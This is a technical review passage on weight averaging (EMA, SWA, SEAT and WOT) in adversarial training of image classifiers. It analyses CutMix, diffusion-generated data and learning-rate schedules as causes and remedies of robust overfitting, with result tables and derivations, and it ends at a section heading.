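The main experiments trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold two-thirds of the way through. They used an EMA of the weights, with a decay of 0.999, only for testing.

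### The average follows its members

With cropping, the ordinary network's robust accuracy jumped when the learning rate fell, then immediately began to decline. The averaged network's accuracy peaked higher but also declined slowly. With CutMix, the ordinary network's accuracy stayed level until the end of training, while the averaged network's kept improving throughout. The CutMix average peaked well above every other average in the comparison.

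The unaveraged MixUp network did not lose accuracy as training continued either, but its best checkpoint was much worse than the best one from cropping. Yet the average of the MixUp run overtook the average of the cropping run. A long average can therefore benefit more from checkpoints that hold their accuracy than from checkpoints that reach a higher peak but soon decline.

These curves come from a 40-step PGD attack. For its final figures, the team chose checkpoints on 1,024 held-out images and tested them with the same mix of stronger attacks that Gowal and colleagues had used. The robust accuracies for the WRN-28-10 were as follows:

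| Alteration | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.47 |
| Padding and cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.78 |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% | about 5 |

The unaveraged CutMix figure is inferred from an ensemble experiment described below. (One caption in the paper gives 53.66% as the averaged result for cropping, so the gain of 0.78 points is less certain than the figures around it.)

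The team hypothesized that averaging helps more when the members keep their accuracy. The last two rows fit this, but the first does not. A network trained on unaltered images should overfit the most, yet averaging improved it the most. A possible reason is that such a network starts to overfit so early that its best checkpoint comes from the period of high learning rate, when the weights still move a lot from step to step. Averaging removes much of the resulting noise. It can thus improve a badly overfitting run considerably and still leave it far behind a run that does not overfit.

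CutMix helped networks of every size that the team tried. All the networks in this table have averaged weights:

| Network | Robust accuracy, cropping | Robust accuracy, CutMix | Clean accuracy, cropping | Clean accuracy, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 52.28% | 83.12% | 80.57% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.52% | 54.80% | 84.68% | 83.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 84.32% | 86.09% |
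| WRN-34-10 | 55.13% | 58.09% | 84.89% | 86.18% |
| WRN-34-20 | 55.69% | 59.25% | 85.80% | 87.80% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 86.02% | 87.25% |

The largest network's 60.07% was a record for training without additional images. CutMix lowered the clean accuracy of the two ResNets, probably because they are too small to fit such varied images well. It also raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on other datasets, by 1.75 points on CIFAR-100, 2.00 on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and only 0.49 on SVHN. The team had expected little gain on SVHN because many of its photographs show several digits, and a pasted patch can make it unclear which one the label refers to.

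How much each method alters the image also matters. Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches, about 20 pixels wide, while MixUp worked best when the blended image stayed close to one of the originals. Stronger blending stopped the overfitting but left the network underfitted. The team suggested that blending destroys fine local detail, whereas pasting a patch preserves it both inside and outside the patch.

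### How the checkpoints differ

The average of the checkpoints from a CutMix run performs better than the individual checkpoints, and their flat accuracy curve does not explain why. If every checkpoint made the same mistakes, their average would make them too. The team therefore compared the predictions of three checkpoints from one CutMix run, at steps 34,000, 36,000 and 38,000, on individual test images under attack. The checkpoints had similar robust accuracies (53.17%, 53.06% and 52.93%), but on the 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made.

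Each checkpoint got about 4,700 images wrong, so nearly a fifth of its errors were on images that both other checkpoints got right. A majority vote of the three would correct all of these errors, but it would also lose every image that only one checkpoint got right. The vote could gain at most 8.9 points over a single checkpoint, and less if it lost many images this way. An attacker who targets the combination would reduce the gain further. A gain of about five points from averaging is plausible given this limit.

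The count has two weaknesses as an explanation of that gain. The team did not report the same count for a cropping run, so the result does not show that CutMix makes checkpoints more diverse than usual. The three checkpoints are also about 20 epochs apart, and the average gives little weight to parameters that old. With a decay of 0.999, parameters more than 2,000 steps old make up only 13.5% of the average. Checkpoints closer together probably share more of their errors.

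The team averaged the predictions of two WRN-28-10 networks from independent training runs. With cropping, the pair reached 55.69%, against 54.44% for one network. With CutMix, the pair reached 56.35%, 3.82 points better than one network. The team concluded that CutMix makes runs more diverse. However, the single cropping network had averaged weights, while the single CutMix network, at about 52.5%, must have been trained without weight averaging. A network without weight averaging has more noise for an ensemble to cancel, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of CutMix on diversity.

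The weight average of a single CutMix run, at 57.50%, was also more robust than the pair of independent CutMix networks, with half the training and half the computation at test time. Averaging many similar checkpoints can evidently give more robustness than combining two independent networks, as long as none of the checkpoints has become less robust.

### How far back the average should reach

The team also varied the EMA's decay from 0.9 to 0.999. Robust accuracy rose with every increase when they used CutMix, but with cropping it peaked at 0.9925 and then fell.

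The difference between the decays is easier to see in epochs. An EMA with decay d averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − d) steps, which carry about 63% of the total weight. At a batch size of 512, one epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 50,000/512, or about 98, steps.

| Decay | Steps covered, 1/(1 − d) | Epochs covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 0.9925 | 133 | 1.4 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 2.0 |
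| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10.2 |

The best average covers little more than one epoch with cropping, but at least ten with CutMix. The best average for CutMix may be longer still, since 0.999 was the largest decay tested. The team explained the short optimum for cropping as a trade-off in which a longer average cancels more of the errors that differ between checkpoints but also includes more checkpoints that have already declined.

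The cut in the learning rate probably also shortens the best averaging window. In a cropping run, the good checkpoints lie between the cut and the decline in robust accuracy. A ten-epoch average taken soon after the cut still contains many weights from before it, and the team saw averaged accuracy dip at this point because the old and new weights were very different. By the time the old weights have faded from the average, the decline has begun. If the cropping baseline of 54.44% used a decay of 0.999 like the other main runs, a shorter average would have scored somewhat higher and reduced the advantage of CutMix.

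The same arithmetic explains why an EMA can postpone robust overfitting but not stop it. Suppose that, after the peak, overfitting moves the weights by the same small amount v at every step, so that the weights k steps ago were w(t) − kv. The EMA at step t is then

$$\bar w(t) = (1-d)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} d^k\,\big(w(t) - kv\big) = w(t) - \frac{d}{1-d}\,v$$

The second equality uses two standard sums, Σdᵏ = 1/(1 − d) and Σkdᵏ = d/(1 − d)². The EMA is where the weights were d/(1 − d) steps earlier, which is 132 steps for a decay of 0.9925 and 999 steps for 0.999. This lag does not grow with t, so the EMA moves in the same direction and at the same speed as the ordinary weights. The same damage therefore appears in the EMA 1.4 epochs later for a decay of 0.9925 and 10 epochs later for 0.999.

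In a long run, an average that lags ten epochs behind the latest checkpoint gains little robust accuracy from the lag itself. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment of Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points in roughly 100 epochs, or about 0.08 points per epoch. At that rate, the lag alone would leave the average about 0.8 points higher at the end of training. Any larger gain at that point has to come from cancelling errors that differ between checkpoints. Robust accuracy usually falls faster at first, so the lag helps more near the peak and less later.

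Raising the decay to 0.9999 would lengthen the delay to about 100 epochs, enough to hide most of the decline in a typical run, but the average would then consist largely of weights from before the learning rate was cut. Under the same steady drift, an equal-weight average trails the ordinary weights by half the time since averaging began. It therefore moves at half their speed and still declines, but more slowly than the run itself.

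### Extra photographs and generated images

Additional training images also stop the members from overfitting, which allows a second comparison. When the DeepMind team added 500,000 pseudo-labelled photographs from outside CIFAR-10, robust overfitting disappeared and averaging still raised robust accuracy.

In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, however, averaging helped only about half as much with the same number of extra images as without them. This is evidence against the idea that averaging always helps more once the checkpoints' robust accuracy stops declining. The checkpoints may disagree less when the training set is large, so averaging would cancel fewer errors. CutMix also helped less with the extra images. It lowered the robust accuracy of an averaged WRN-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06% and raised that of the much larger WRN-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56%.

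Generated images can replace the extra photographs. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new images that resemble its training set, so one trained on CIFAR-10 alone can supply any number of new images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used EDM, a newer diffusion model, and set a record of 70.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

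Their experiments also contain one of the clearest measurements of how far an averaged network can decline. Their standard settings include an EMA with a decay of 0.995. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images and ran AutoAttack on the best and last checkpoints:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy | Best-last gap |
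|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | −0.15 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.02 |

(A gap can be slightly negative because Wang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint with a PGD attack on held-out images.)

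Without generated images, the network lost nine points despite the averaging. This is expected from the arithmetic above, because the EMA trailed the ordinary weights by only two epochs and the run continued for 309 epochs after its peak. With 500,000 or more generated images and the same averaging, the drop disappeared, so the difference between these runs must come from the data.

This benefit did not require processing more images, since every epoch still consisted of 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images. Over 400 epochs, a network with 100,000 generated images trained on each about 140 times and still overfitted, while a network with 500,000 trained on each about 28 times without overfitting. As the generated set grew, accuracy on the training images fell and test accuracy rose, which fits the view that memorisation causes the decline.

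Repeating real images does not by itself explain robust overfitting. In their longest run with 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues trained for 2,400 epochs, with real images making up one fifth of the training images. The network saw each real image about 480 times, yet its robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 67.31% at the best checkpoint to 67.30% at the last. With only real images, the decline began after about 90 passes. One possible explanation is that the network can always reduce its loss on unfamiliar images, so the hard real images never dominate its weight updates.

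The quality of the generated images mattered as well as their number. When the diffusion model used only five steps to turn noise into an image, its output was clearly further from real photographs by a standard statistical measure. A WRN-28-10 trained with a million of these images reached 57.78%, which was still better than training without generated images. With 20 steps, it reached 63.35%.

CutMix lost its advantage when training used a million generated images. A network trained with ordinary cropping and flipping scored 63.35%, and one trained with CutMix scored 62.81%. The difference is small but probably real, since five repeated runs of the ordinary version had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If the main benefit of CutMix is to stop the members from declining, it would add little when generated images already prevent that decline.

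### The leading recipes in 2025 and 2026

The training recipe of Wang and colleagues has become the standard starting point for record attempts. In April 2026, all ten of the top CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench either used generated images or built on a network trained with them. The top entry is a WRN-94-16 trained with 300 million generated images, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, but its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which is more computation than most research groups have available.

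Bartoldson and colleagues still average weights, with the same decay of 0.995, but the averaging can hardly be protecting their network from overfitting. At their batch size of 2,048, the average covers about 200 steps, or 410,000 images, which is less than 0.1% of the 500 million images processed in training.

Averaging may not even change the final network much. Bartoldson and colleagues and Wang and colleagues lower the learning rate along a cosine curve. If the curve ends close to zero, as it normally does, the learning rate during the last 200 steps is far below a thousandth of its peak. The weights then barely move, so their average is almost identical to the last checkpoint. In the DeepMind experiments with extra photographs, by contrast, the learning rate stayed at a tenth of its starting value until the end, which left much more noise for the average to remove. Testing whether averaging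 still helps the leading networks would require comparing the averaged and final weights from the same run.

RobustBench has one older comparison, between two versions of a WRN-34-R from the same 2021 paper, both trained with external data. The version with an EMA has a robust accuracy of 62.54%, and the other has 61.56%. The gain of 0.98 points is close to what Gowal and colleagues measured, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether the EMA is the only difference between the two versions.

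MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score on the same leaderboard, 75.28%. It adds an operation to the trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues. An attack adapted to that operation lowers the score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second. The network's weights come from the same training recipe, which includes weight averaging.

A vision transformer has since scored higher than the top-ranked WideResNet under AutoAttack. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (74.94% in one table) in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a large transformer for 10,000 epochs with the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues had released. They kept the EMA but dropped early stopping and tested the last checkpoint, which would have substantially lowered robust accuracy in 2020.

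Wu and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer with different shares of generated images. After 1,000 epochs, its robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated and 56.85% when none were. The second figure is surprisingly high after such a long run on real images alone, given that the averaged WRN-28-10 of Wang and colleagues had fallen to 46.47% under a 40-step attack after only 400 epochs. Wu and colleagues used strong weight decay, heavy label smoothing and a different optimiser, any of which may have limited the overfitting. They do not report the best checkpoint of that run, so its accuracy may also have declined from a higher peak.

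In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked Wang and colleagues' 2023 network first on CIFAR-100, with 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues' large transformer reached 44.07%.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) add to this recipe in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They describe generated data as arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. Besides generating data with a diffusion model, they train the classifier so that its internal features for an attacked image resemble those the diffusion model computes for the original image with some noise added. This improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They probably average weights too, since they mainly follow the settings of Wang and colleagues, but the new gains come from the additional training signal.

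## Self-ensemble adversarial training and the learning rate

In the experiments so far, averages declined when their members did, which suggests that overfitted members caused the decline. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness*, attributed the decline to the learning rate instead. They argued that once the learning rate gets small, successive members become nearly identical and averaging them adds nothing. Their method, SEAT, combines an EMA of the weights with a gentler learning-rate schedule.

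### The SEAT algorithm

At every training step t, SEAT does the following.

1. Attack a batch of images with ten steps of PGD, using the current weights θ.
2. Update θ on the attacked images in the usual way.
3. Update the average θ̃ with the new weights:

$$\tilde\theta \leftarrow \alpha'\,\tilde\theta + (1-\alpha')\,\theta, \qquad \alpha' = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{t}{t+c}\right)$$

Like DeepMind's EMA, SEAT does not change how the model is trained, because neither the attack nor the weight update uses the averaged weights. It adds almost no computation. Training a ResNet-18 took 273 minutes with SEAT and 272 without.

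The fraction t/(t + c) is a warm-up rule that keeps nearly random early weights out of the average. While it applies, the newest weights get a share of c/(t + c), so the average covers roughly the last 1 + t/c steps. With c = 10, that is 2 steps at step 10 and 100 steps at step 990. The average covers more steps until α' reaches its maximum, α, and after that it is an ordinary EMA.

Wang and Wang tried values of c up to 10,000 and found that large ones lowered robustness. They said this was because a large c leaves out more of the early members. But in the formula as printed, a large c shortens the average throughout the run. With c = 10,000 and a batch size of 128, the average would cover fewer than six steps even at the end of 120 epochs.

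The learning rate follows a piecewise linear schedule. For the ResNet-18, it stays at 0.01 until epoch 40, then falls to 0.001 at epoch 60 and 0.0001 at epoch 120.

### What the main comparison measures

Wang and Wang compared SEAT with single networks and with two prediction ensembles. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
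|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.32% | 48.29% | 44.37% |
| TRADES | 83.91% | 54.25% | 48.20% |
| MART | 83.12% | 55.43% | 48.13% |
| Ensemble of four training methods | 85.41% | 55.20% | 46.17% |
| Ensemble of five TRADES networks | 83.57% | 53.88% | 49.20% |
| SEAT | 83.70% | 56.02% | 51.30% |

MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts extra weight on images the network gets wrong. (The AutoAttack figure for SEAT is slightly too high. One component of AutoAttack, run separately, lowered accuracy to 50.88%, and the full bundle cannot leave more images standing than any of its parts.)

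SEAT beats plain training by 6.93 points, but the two also use different learning-rate schedules. When Wang and Wang ran SEAT with the usual staircase schedule, which cuts the rate abruptly at a few epochs, it scored 45.85%, only 1.48 points above plain training. The other 5.45 points came with the switch to a piecewise linear schedule. Wang and Wang give no AutoAttack result for a plain network on that schedule, so some of those points might have appeared without any averaging.

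The methods may also differ in weight decay. Wang and Wang used 0.0035 for the ResNet-18, seven times the highest value that Pang and colleagues compared. In that comparison, changing weight decay alone shifted robust accuracy by seven points. Wang and Wang took some of the competing methods from other groups' code and do not say whether those used the same value. Their plain baseline is also weak, at 44.37%. Yu and colleagues measured 47.99% at the best checkpoint of a plain ResNet-18 and 42.08% at the last, so the baseline probably comes from a checkpoint that had already overfitted.

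The prediction ensembles combine separately trained networks rather than checkpoints of one run, so they do not show whether averaging weights is better than averaging predictions. One ensemble, which includes TRADES, MART, FAT and GAIRAT, was less robust than TRADES or MART alone. GAIRAT had a fifth of the vote, although it scored only 31.25% under AutoAttack, compared with 54.76% under PGD-20. The other ensemble averages five networks trained with different strengths of the TRADES penalty. A fair comparison would average the predictions of checkpoints saved from a SEAT run.

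On a larger network, WRN-32-10, SEAT reached 55.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.17% for plain adversarial training. With a staircase learning rate schedule, SEAT reached only 49.96%, so on this network too, most of its advantage came with the schedule.

### From averaged weights to averaged predictions

A first-order approximation suggests that a model with averaged weights predicts roughly what an ensemble of the individual models would predict. Wang and Wang base their explanation on the difference this approximation leaves out, so the size of that difference matters.

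Let the members have weights θ₁ to θ_T, and let the average give them shares β₁ to β_T that add up to one, so that θ̃ = Σβₜθₜ. Let f(θ) be the network's output for one image and one class. Expanding each member's output around θ̃ gives

$$f(\theta_t) = f(\tilde\theta) + \nabla f(\tilde\theta)\cdot(\theta_t-\tilde\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_t-\tilde\theta)^\top H\,(\theta_t-\tilde\theta) + \dots$$

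where H contains the second derivatives of f and describes how curved the output is as the weights change. Now multiply each line by βₜ and add them up. The middle terms cancel for unequal shares just as they do for equal ones, which leaves

$$\sum_t \beta_t f(\theta_t) - f(\tilde\theta) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \beta_t\,(\theta_t-\tilde\theta)^\top H\,(\theta_t-\tilde\theta)$$

Averaging the members' outputs and averaging their weights therefore give results that differ only at second order, by an amount that shrinks with the square of the distance between members. The members' own outputs differ at first order, roughly in proportion to that distance. For example, if a network has a single weight θ and output θ², members with weights 0.9 and 1.1 have outputs 0.81 and 1.21. These average to 1.01, while the average weight gives an output of 1.00. The members' outputs differ by 0.40, and the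 two combinations differ by 0.01. If the members' weights were ten times closer together, these differences would be 0.04 and 0.0001.

Izmailov and colleagues derived this for equal shares and then measured it in ordinary training, with a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Successive checkpoints gave the same label to at most 87.33% of test images, while the weight-averaged network and the prediction ensemble agreed on 95.26%. The average distance between predicted probabilities, however, was 0.126 for successive checkpoints and 0.079 for the averaged network and the ensemble, so the second-order difference was more than half as large as the first-order one. Their checkpoints came from a cyclical learning rate, which keeps members far apart, so the approximation should be better for the closely spaced members of an EMA.

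### Linear in the pixels or in the weights

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* justifies the same equivalence differently. It says adversarially trained networks are commonly known to tend to be locally linear, and cites three papers. If a network's output were linear in its weights, the second-order term would be zero. But at least two of the three papers are about changes to the image rather than to the weights.

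Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from a straight line within the attack limit:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

Only the image x changes in this formula, while the weights stay fixed. For a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 when training used one or two attack steps and around 0.1 when it used four or more. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) also studied attacks on images in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Chen and colleagues, the remaining citation, argued that averaging makes the loss flatter with respect to the weights. That is closer to what the equivalence requires, but a flat loss around the finished average does not show that the outputs are linear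 between the sets of weights that were averaged.

A network can be linear in the input image without being linear in its weights. For example, a network that outputs w₁w₂x is linear in its input x for any fixed weights. Two members with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both output zero, and so does their prediction ensemble, but a network with their average weights, (1, 1), outputs x. The equivalence between averaging weights and averaging predictions therefore has to rest on the members' weights being close together, and none of these papers measured how well it holds in an adversarial training run.

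### Whether SEAT gains from differing from an ensemble

Wang and Wang also argued that SEAT works well because it differs from an ensemble. They proved that the difference is of second order only if the prediction ensemble weights its members exactly as the EMA does. An ensemble that weights its members equally generally differs from SEAT at first order. From this they concluded that SEAT differs from the averaged prediction of past networks, whose performance suffers because late networks are so similar.

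(The proof has a small gap. It assumes that no two members have the same weights, but different shares can still produce the same average. With members at 0, 1 and 2, equal shares give 1, and so does half of each outer member. This is unlikely to matter in a network with millions of weights.)

The theorem does not support the conclusion. Let θ̄ be the equal-weight average of the members. The first-order difference between the equal-share ensemble and SEAT is then

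$$\nabla f(\tilde\theta)\cdot(\bar\theta - \tilde\theta)$$

which mainly reflects that an EMA uses more recent weights than an equal average does. If late members are too alike to be useful, putting more weight on them should be a disadvantage. A difference also has no built-in direction: moving away from an ensemble's prediction can lose accuracy as easily as gain it.

The DeepMind team took the opposite view, attributing the benefit of weight averaging to its similarity to an ensemble. Evidence from ordinary training slightly favours this explanation. With equal training time, Izmailov and colleagues' weight-averaged WRN-28-10 had a clean accuracy of 81.46% on CIFAR-100, against 82.27% for a prediction ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the averaged model reached 96.45% and the ensemble 96.36%. Averaging weights instead of predictions made little difference, so the benefit presumably comes from what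 the two methods have in common. Settling the question for robust accuracy would require attacking both a SEAT model and a prediction ensemble that gives the same members the same shares.

### Why late members become alike

SEAT also overfits. Its robust accuracy falls late in training, and a rerun in *MEAT* (2024) found a gap of 7.3 points between the best and last checkpoints. Wang and Wang call this decline "deterioration" and attribute it to "homogenisation", in which successive ensemble members make nearly the same predictions because the learning rate has been cut. Each weight update is the learning rate times a gradient, so after a tenfold cut, a gradient of the same size moves the weights only a tenth as far.

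They measured this by comparing the network at epoch e with those of the previous m epochs:

$$\Delta_e = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \min_{1\le i\le m}\left|f_{\theta_e}(x,y) - f_{\theta_{e-i}}(x,y)\right|$$

Δ is the smallest change in an image's output relative to any of the earlier networks, averaged over the images in the dataset D. With a staircase schedule, Δ fell as training went on, and homogenisation got worse after epochs 76, 91 and 111. But taking the minimum exaggerates the similarity. If the output for an image was 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 in the last three epochs and is 0.6 now, the image counts as unchanged.

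It is still very plausible that late members are alike. Izmailov and colleagues showed the opposite case in ordinary training, using a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100 at a constant learning rate of 0.05. The individual networks stayed at about 65% accuracy, while the average of their weights reached 81.7%. When the learning rate fell in the usual way, an EMA did about as well as the ordinary network. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) likewise reports that averaging improves final performance only minimally when a schedule already lowers the learning rate.

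But this explains only why averaging stops helping. If the members are nearly identical, their average is about as robust as any one of them, and it gets worse only if they do. In ordinary training, late members are also alike, and the average matches the ordinary network without getting worse.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) report results in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* from which we can estimate how much of the decline each explanation accounts for. (Yisen Wang is also an author of the SEAT paper.) The team trained networks for 200 epochs with a staircase schedule and tested both the ordinary weights and an EMA with a decay of 0.999. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, and the ResNet-18 is slightly modified.

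| Dataset and network | Ordinary weights, best to last | Fall | EMA, best to last | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.51% to 42.31% | 5.20 | 49.89% to 43.83% | 6.06 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 51.94% to 45.87% | 6.07 | 52.65% to 46.34% | 6.31 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.84% to 19.80% | 5.04 | 25.83% to 20.51% | 5.32 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 17.29% to 14.19% | 3.10 | 19.47% to 15.56% | 3.91 |

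For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the EMA's advantage over the ordinary weights shrank from 2.38 points to 1.52, as homogenisation would predict. That accounts for 0.86 points of the EMA's 6.06-point fall. The other 5.20 points, or 86%, match the decline of the members. In the other rows, the members' decline accounts for 79% to 96% of the fall. The split is rough because the ordinary weights and the EMA reach their best checkpoints at different epochs, but homogenisation clearly accounts for the smaller part.

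*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion theoretically. In its model of training, cutting the learning rate makes the weights vary less from step to step, which accompanies the early jump in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy later declines because the loss grows steadily more curved, despite the smaller spread of the weights. On this account, the reduced variation that makes ensemble members alike is initially good for robustness.

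### Five schedules

If a small learning rate is to blame, SEAT should do better with a schedule that lowers it gradually. Wang and Wang tested five schedules with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Schedule | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 80.91% | 54.58% | 45.85% |
| Warm-up | 82.74% | 55.31% | 45.82% |
| Cosine | 83.00% | 55.09% | 50.48% |
| Piecewise linear | 83.70% | 56.02% | 51.30% |
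| Cyclic | 83.14% | 56.03% | 51.44% |

Under PGD-20, the schedules differ by only 1.5 points, but under AutoAttack the staircase and warm-up schedules trail the others by about five. Wang and Wang suggest that members trained against PGD still resist PGD well even after they have deteriorated. That cannot be the whole reason, because plain adversarial training used the same attack and scored only four points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, while SEAT with a staircase schedule scored almost nine points lower.

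Robust accuracy fell somewhat after its peak under all five schedules. With the gentler piecewise linear and cosine schedules, it peaked much later than with the staircase schedule and fell more slowly. With the cyclic schedule, it improved late in training.

It is unclear when in training the figures in the table were measured. The main text says they come from the best checkpoints, while the appendix calls them final results. If they come from the best checkpoints, 45.85% is surprisingly low for the staircase schedule, since Wang, Li and colleagues measured a peak of 49.89% for a very similar average. If they are final results, 51.30% for the piecewise linear schedule is hard to reconcile with the later rerun. The five-point advantage of the gentle schedules may partly come from comparing networks at different stages of overfitting.

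Wang, Li and colleagues reported both checkpoints. They replaced the abrupt cuts between epochs 100 and 200 with gradual ones that ended at the same low rate, and tested the EMA with AutoAttack:

| Schedule | Best | Last | Best-last gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 49.89% | 43.83% | 6.06 |
| Cosine | 50.59% | 44.08% | 6.51 |
| Linear | 50.67% | 44.63% | 6.04 |

The gradual schedules raised the EMA's peak by 0.7 to 0.8 points and left the gap essentially unchanged. Rice and colleagues, by contrast, found that smoother schedules lower the peak of a single network. The results probably differ because a higher learning rate adds noise, which hurts a single network but mostly cancels in an average.

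### How far the learning rate falls

The size of the cut mattered far more than its smoothness. Wang, Li and colleagues kept the staircase but divided the learning rate by smaller factors than the usual ten. The EMA of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 then had these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Rate divided by | Best | Last | Best-last gap | Last clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 50.80% | 50.75% | 0.05 | 81.27% |
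| 1.5 | 50.81% | 50.58% | 0.23 | 82.39% |
| 4 | 50.38% | 46.95% | 3.43 | 85.38% |
| 10 | 49.89% | 43.83% | 6.06 | 84.94% |

With a factor of 1.3 instead of ten, the gap nearly disappeared and the peak was almost a point higher, but clean accuracy at the end of training was about 3.7 points lower.

This confirms that the learning rate matters, but it fits both explanations. A high rate keeps members different from one another, and it also keeps them from overfitting. In Wang, Li and colleagues' plain runs, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed level as long as the rate remained at 0.1, and began to fall whenever they cut it. Larger cuts made the decline worse. (On SVHN, however, Rice and colleagues saw a decline before any cut.)

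They argue that a small learning rate lets the network memorise faint patterns that it previously could not fit. To make a training image of a cat look like a dog, the attacker adds a faint dog-like pattern. After the learning rate is cut, the network learns to classify that image as a cat anyway, so it associates the pattern with cats. The attacker can then make the network classify a new image of a dog as a cat by adding more of the dog-like pattern.

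To test this, they collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and showed them to networks from epoch 150 or later. The later networks classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly if the learning rate had not been cut, but most of them correctly if it had. Mistakes between pairs of classes also became more symmetric after the cut, as the explanation predicts. For example, if the network had mistaken many training cats for dogs before the cut, it mistook more test dogs for cats afterwards.

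Averaging may do well at a high learning rate because it replaces part of the cut. *WSM* (2025), a paper on training language models, shows the connection. Start from weights θ₀, let training subtract the updates g₁ to g_k, and give the checkpoint after update j a share c_j of the average. The average is then

$$\hat\theta = \theta_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,g_i, \qquad w_i = \sum_{j=i}^{k} c_j$$

An equal average of checkpoints weights each update by the share of checkpoints that come after it. With four checkpoints and one update before each, the updates count for 100%, 75%, 50% and 25%, as if the learning rate had been falling. But all the gradients were computed while the network was training at the full rate. Averaging can therefore remove the noise of a high learning rate without the low-rate phase in which the network memorises the training data.

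*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* reports that, in ordinary training, replacing the learning-rate schedule entirely with weight averaging always gave worse results than lowering the rate. In adversarial training, a low rate itself harms robustness, which would explain why the EMA with the smallest rate cut was more robust than the one with the largest.

### Separating similar members from overfitted ones

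When members are alike but not overfitted, their average should still get worse if homogenisation causes the decline, but it should hold steady if overfitted members are the cause.

The experiments with generated images are close to this case. The cosine schedule of Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) probably left the last members nearly identical. Even so, their average did not decline with 500,000 generated images, whereas it lost nine points with real images only. The DeepMind experiments with CutMix suggest the same thing but are less decisive, because checkpoints from the CutMix run still made many different mistakes after the learning-rate cut.

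Nobody has tested the reverse case, in which members are overfitted but different. One could train several networks from different random starts on the same staircase schedule, take the last checkpoint of each, and average their predictions. If similarity between members is the main problem, this ensemble should recover most of the robust accuracy that the networks lost after their best checkpoints. If overfitting is the problem, the ensemble should gain a point or two of robust accuracy and remain well below an ensemble of the best checkpoints from the same runs.

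A more complete experiment would test a small and a large learning-rate cut, each with and without generated images. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses a related design for language models, changing only the learning rate at the end of training and, separately, which weights to keep as the final model. For SEAT, one would record the robust accuracy of the members in each run, how often they disagree under attack, and the robust accuracy of their average. The run with a large cut and generated images matters most, because its members should be similar without being overfitted.

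## Learning how much each stretch of training should count

SWA and EMA fix each checkpoint's share of the average in advance, whether or not that checkpoint has overfitted. In *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead learned the shares from images held out of training. They report that their method, Weighted Optimization Trajectories (WOT), completely prevents robust overfitting.

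### How WOT sets its coefficients

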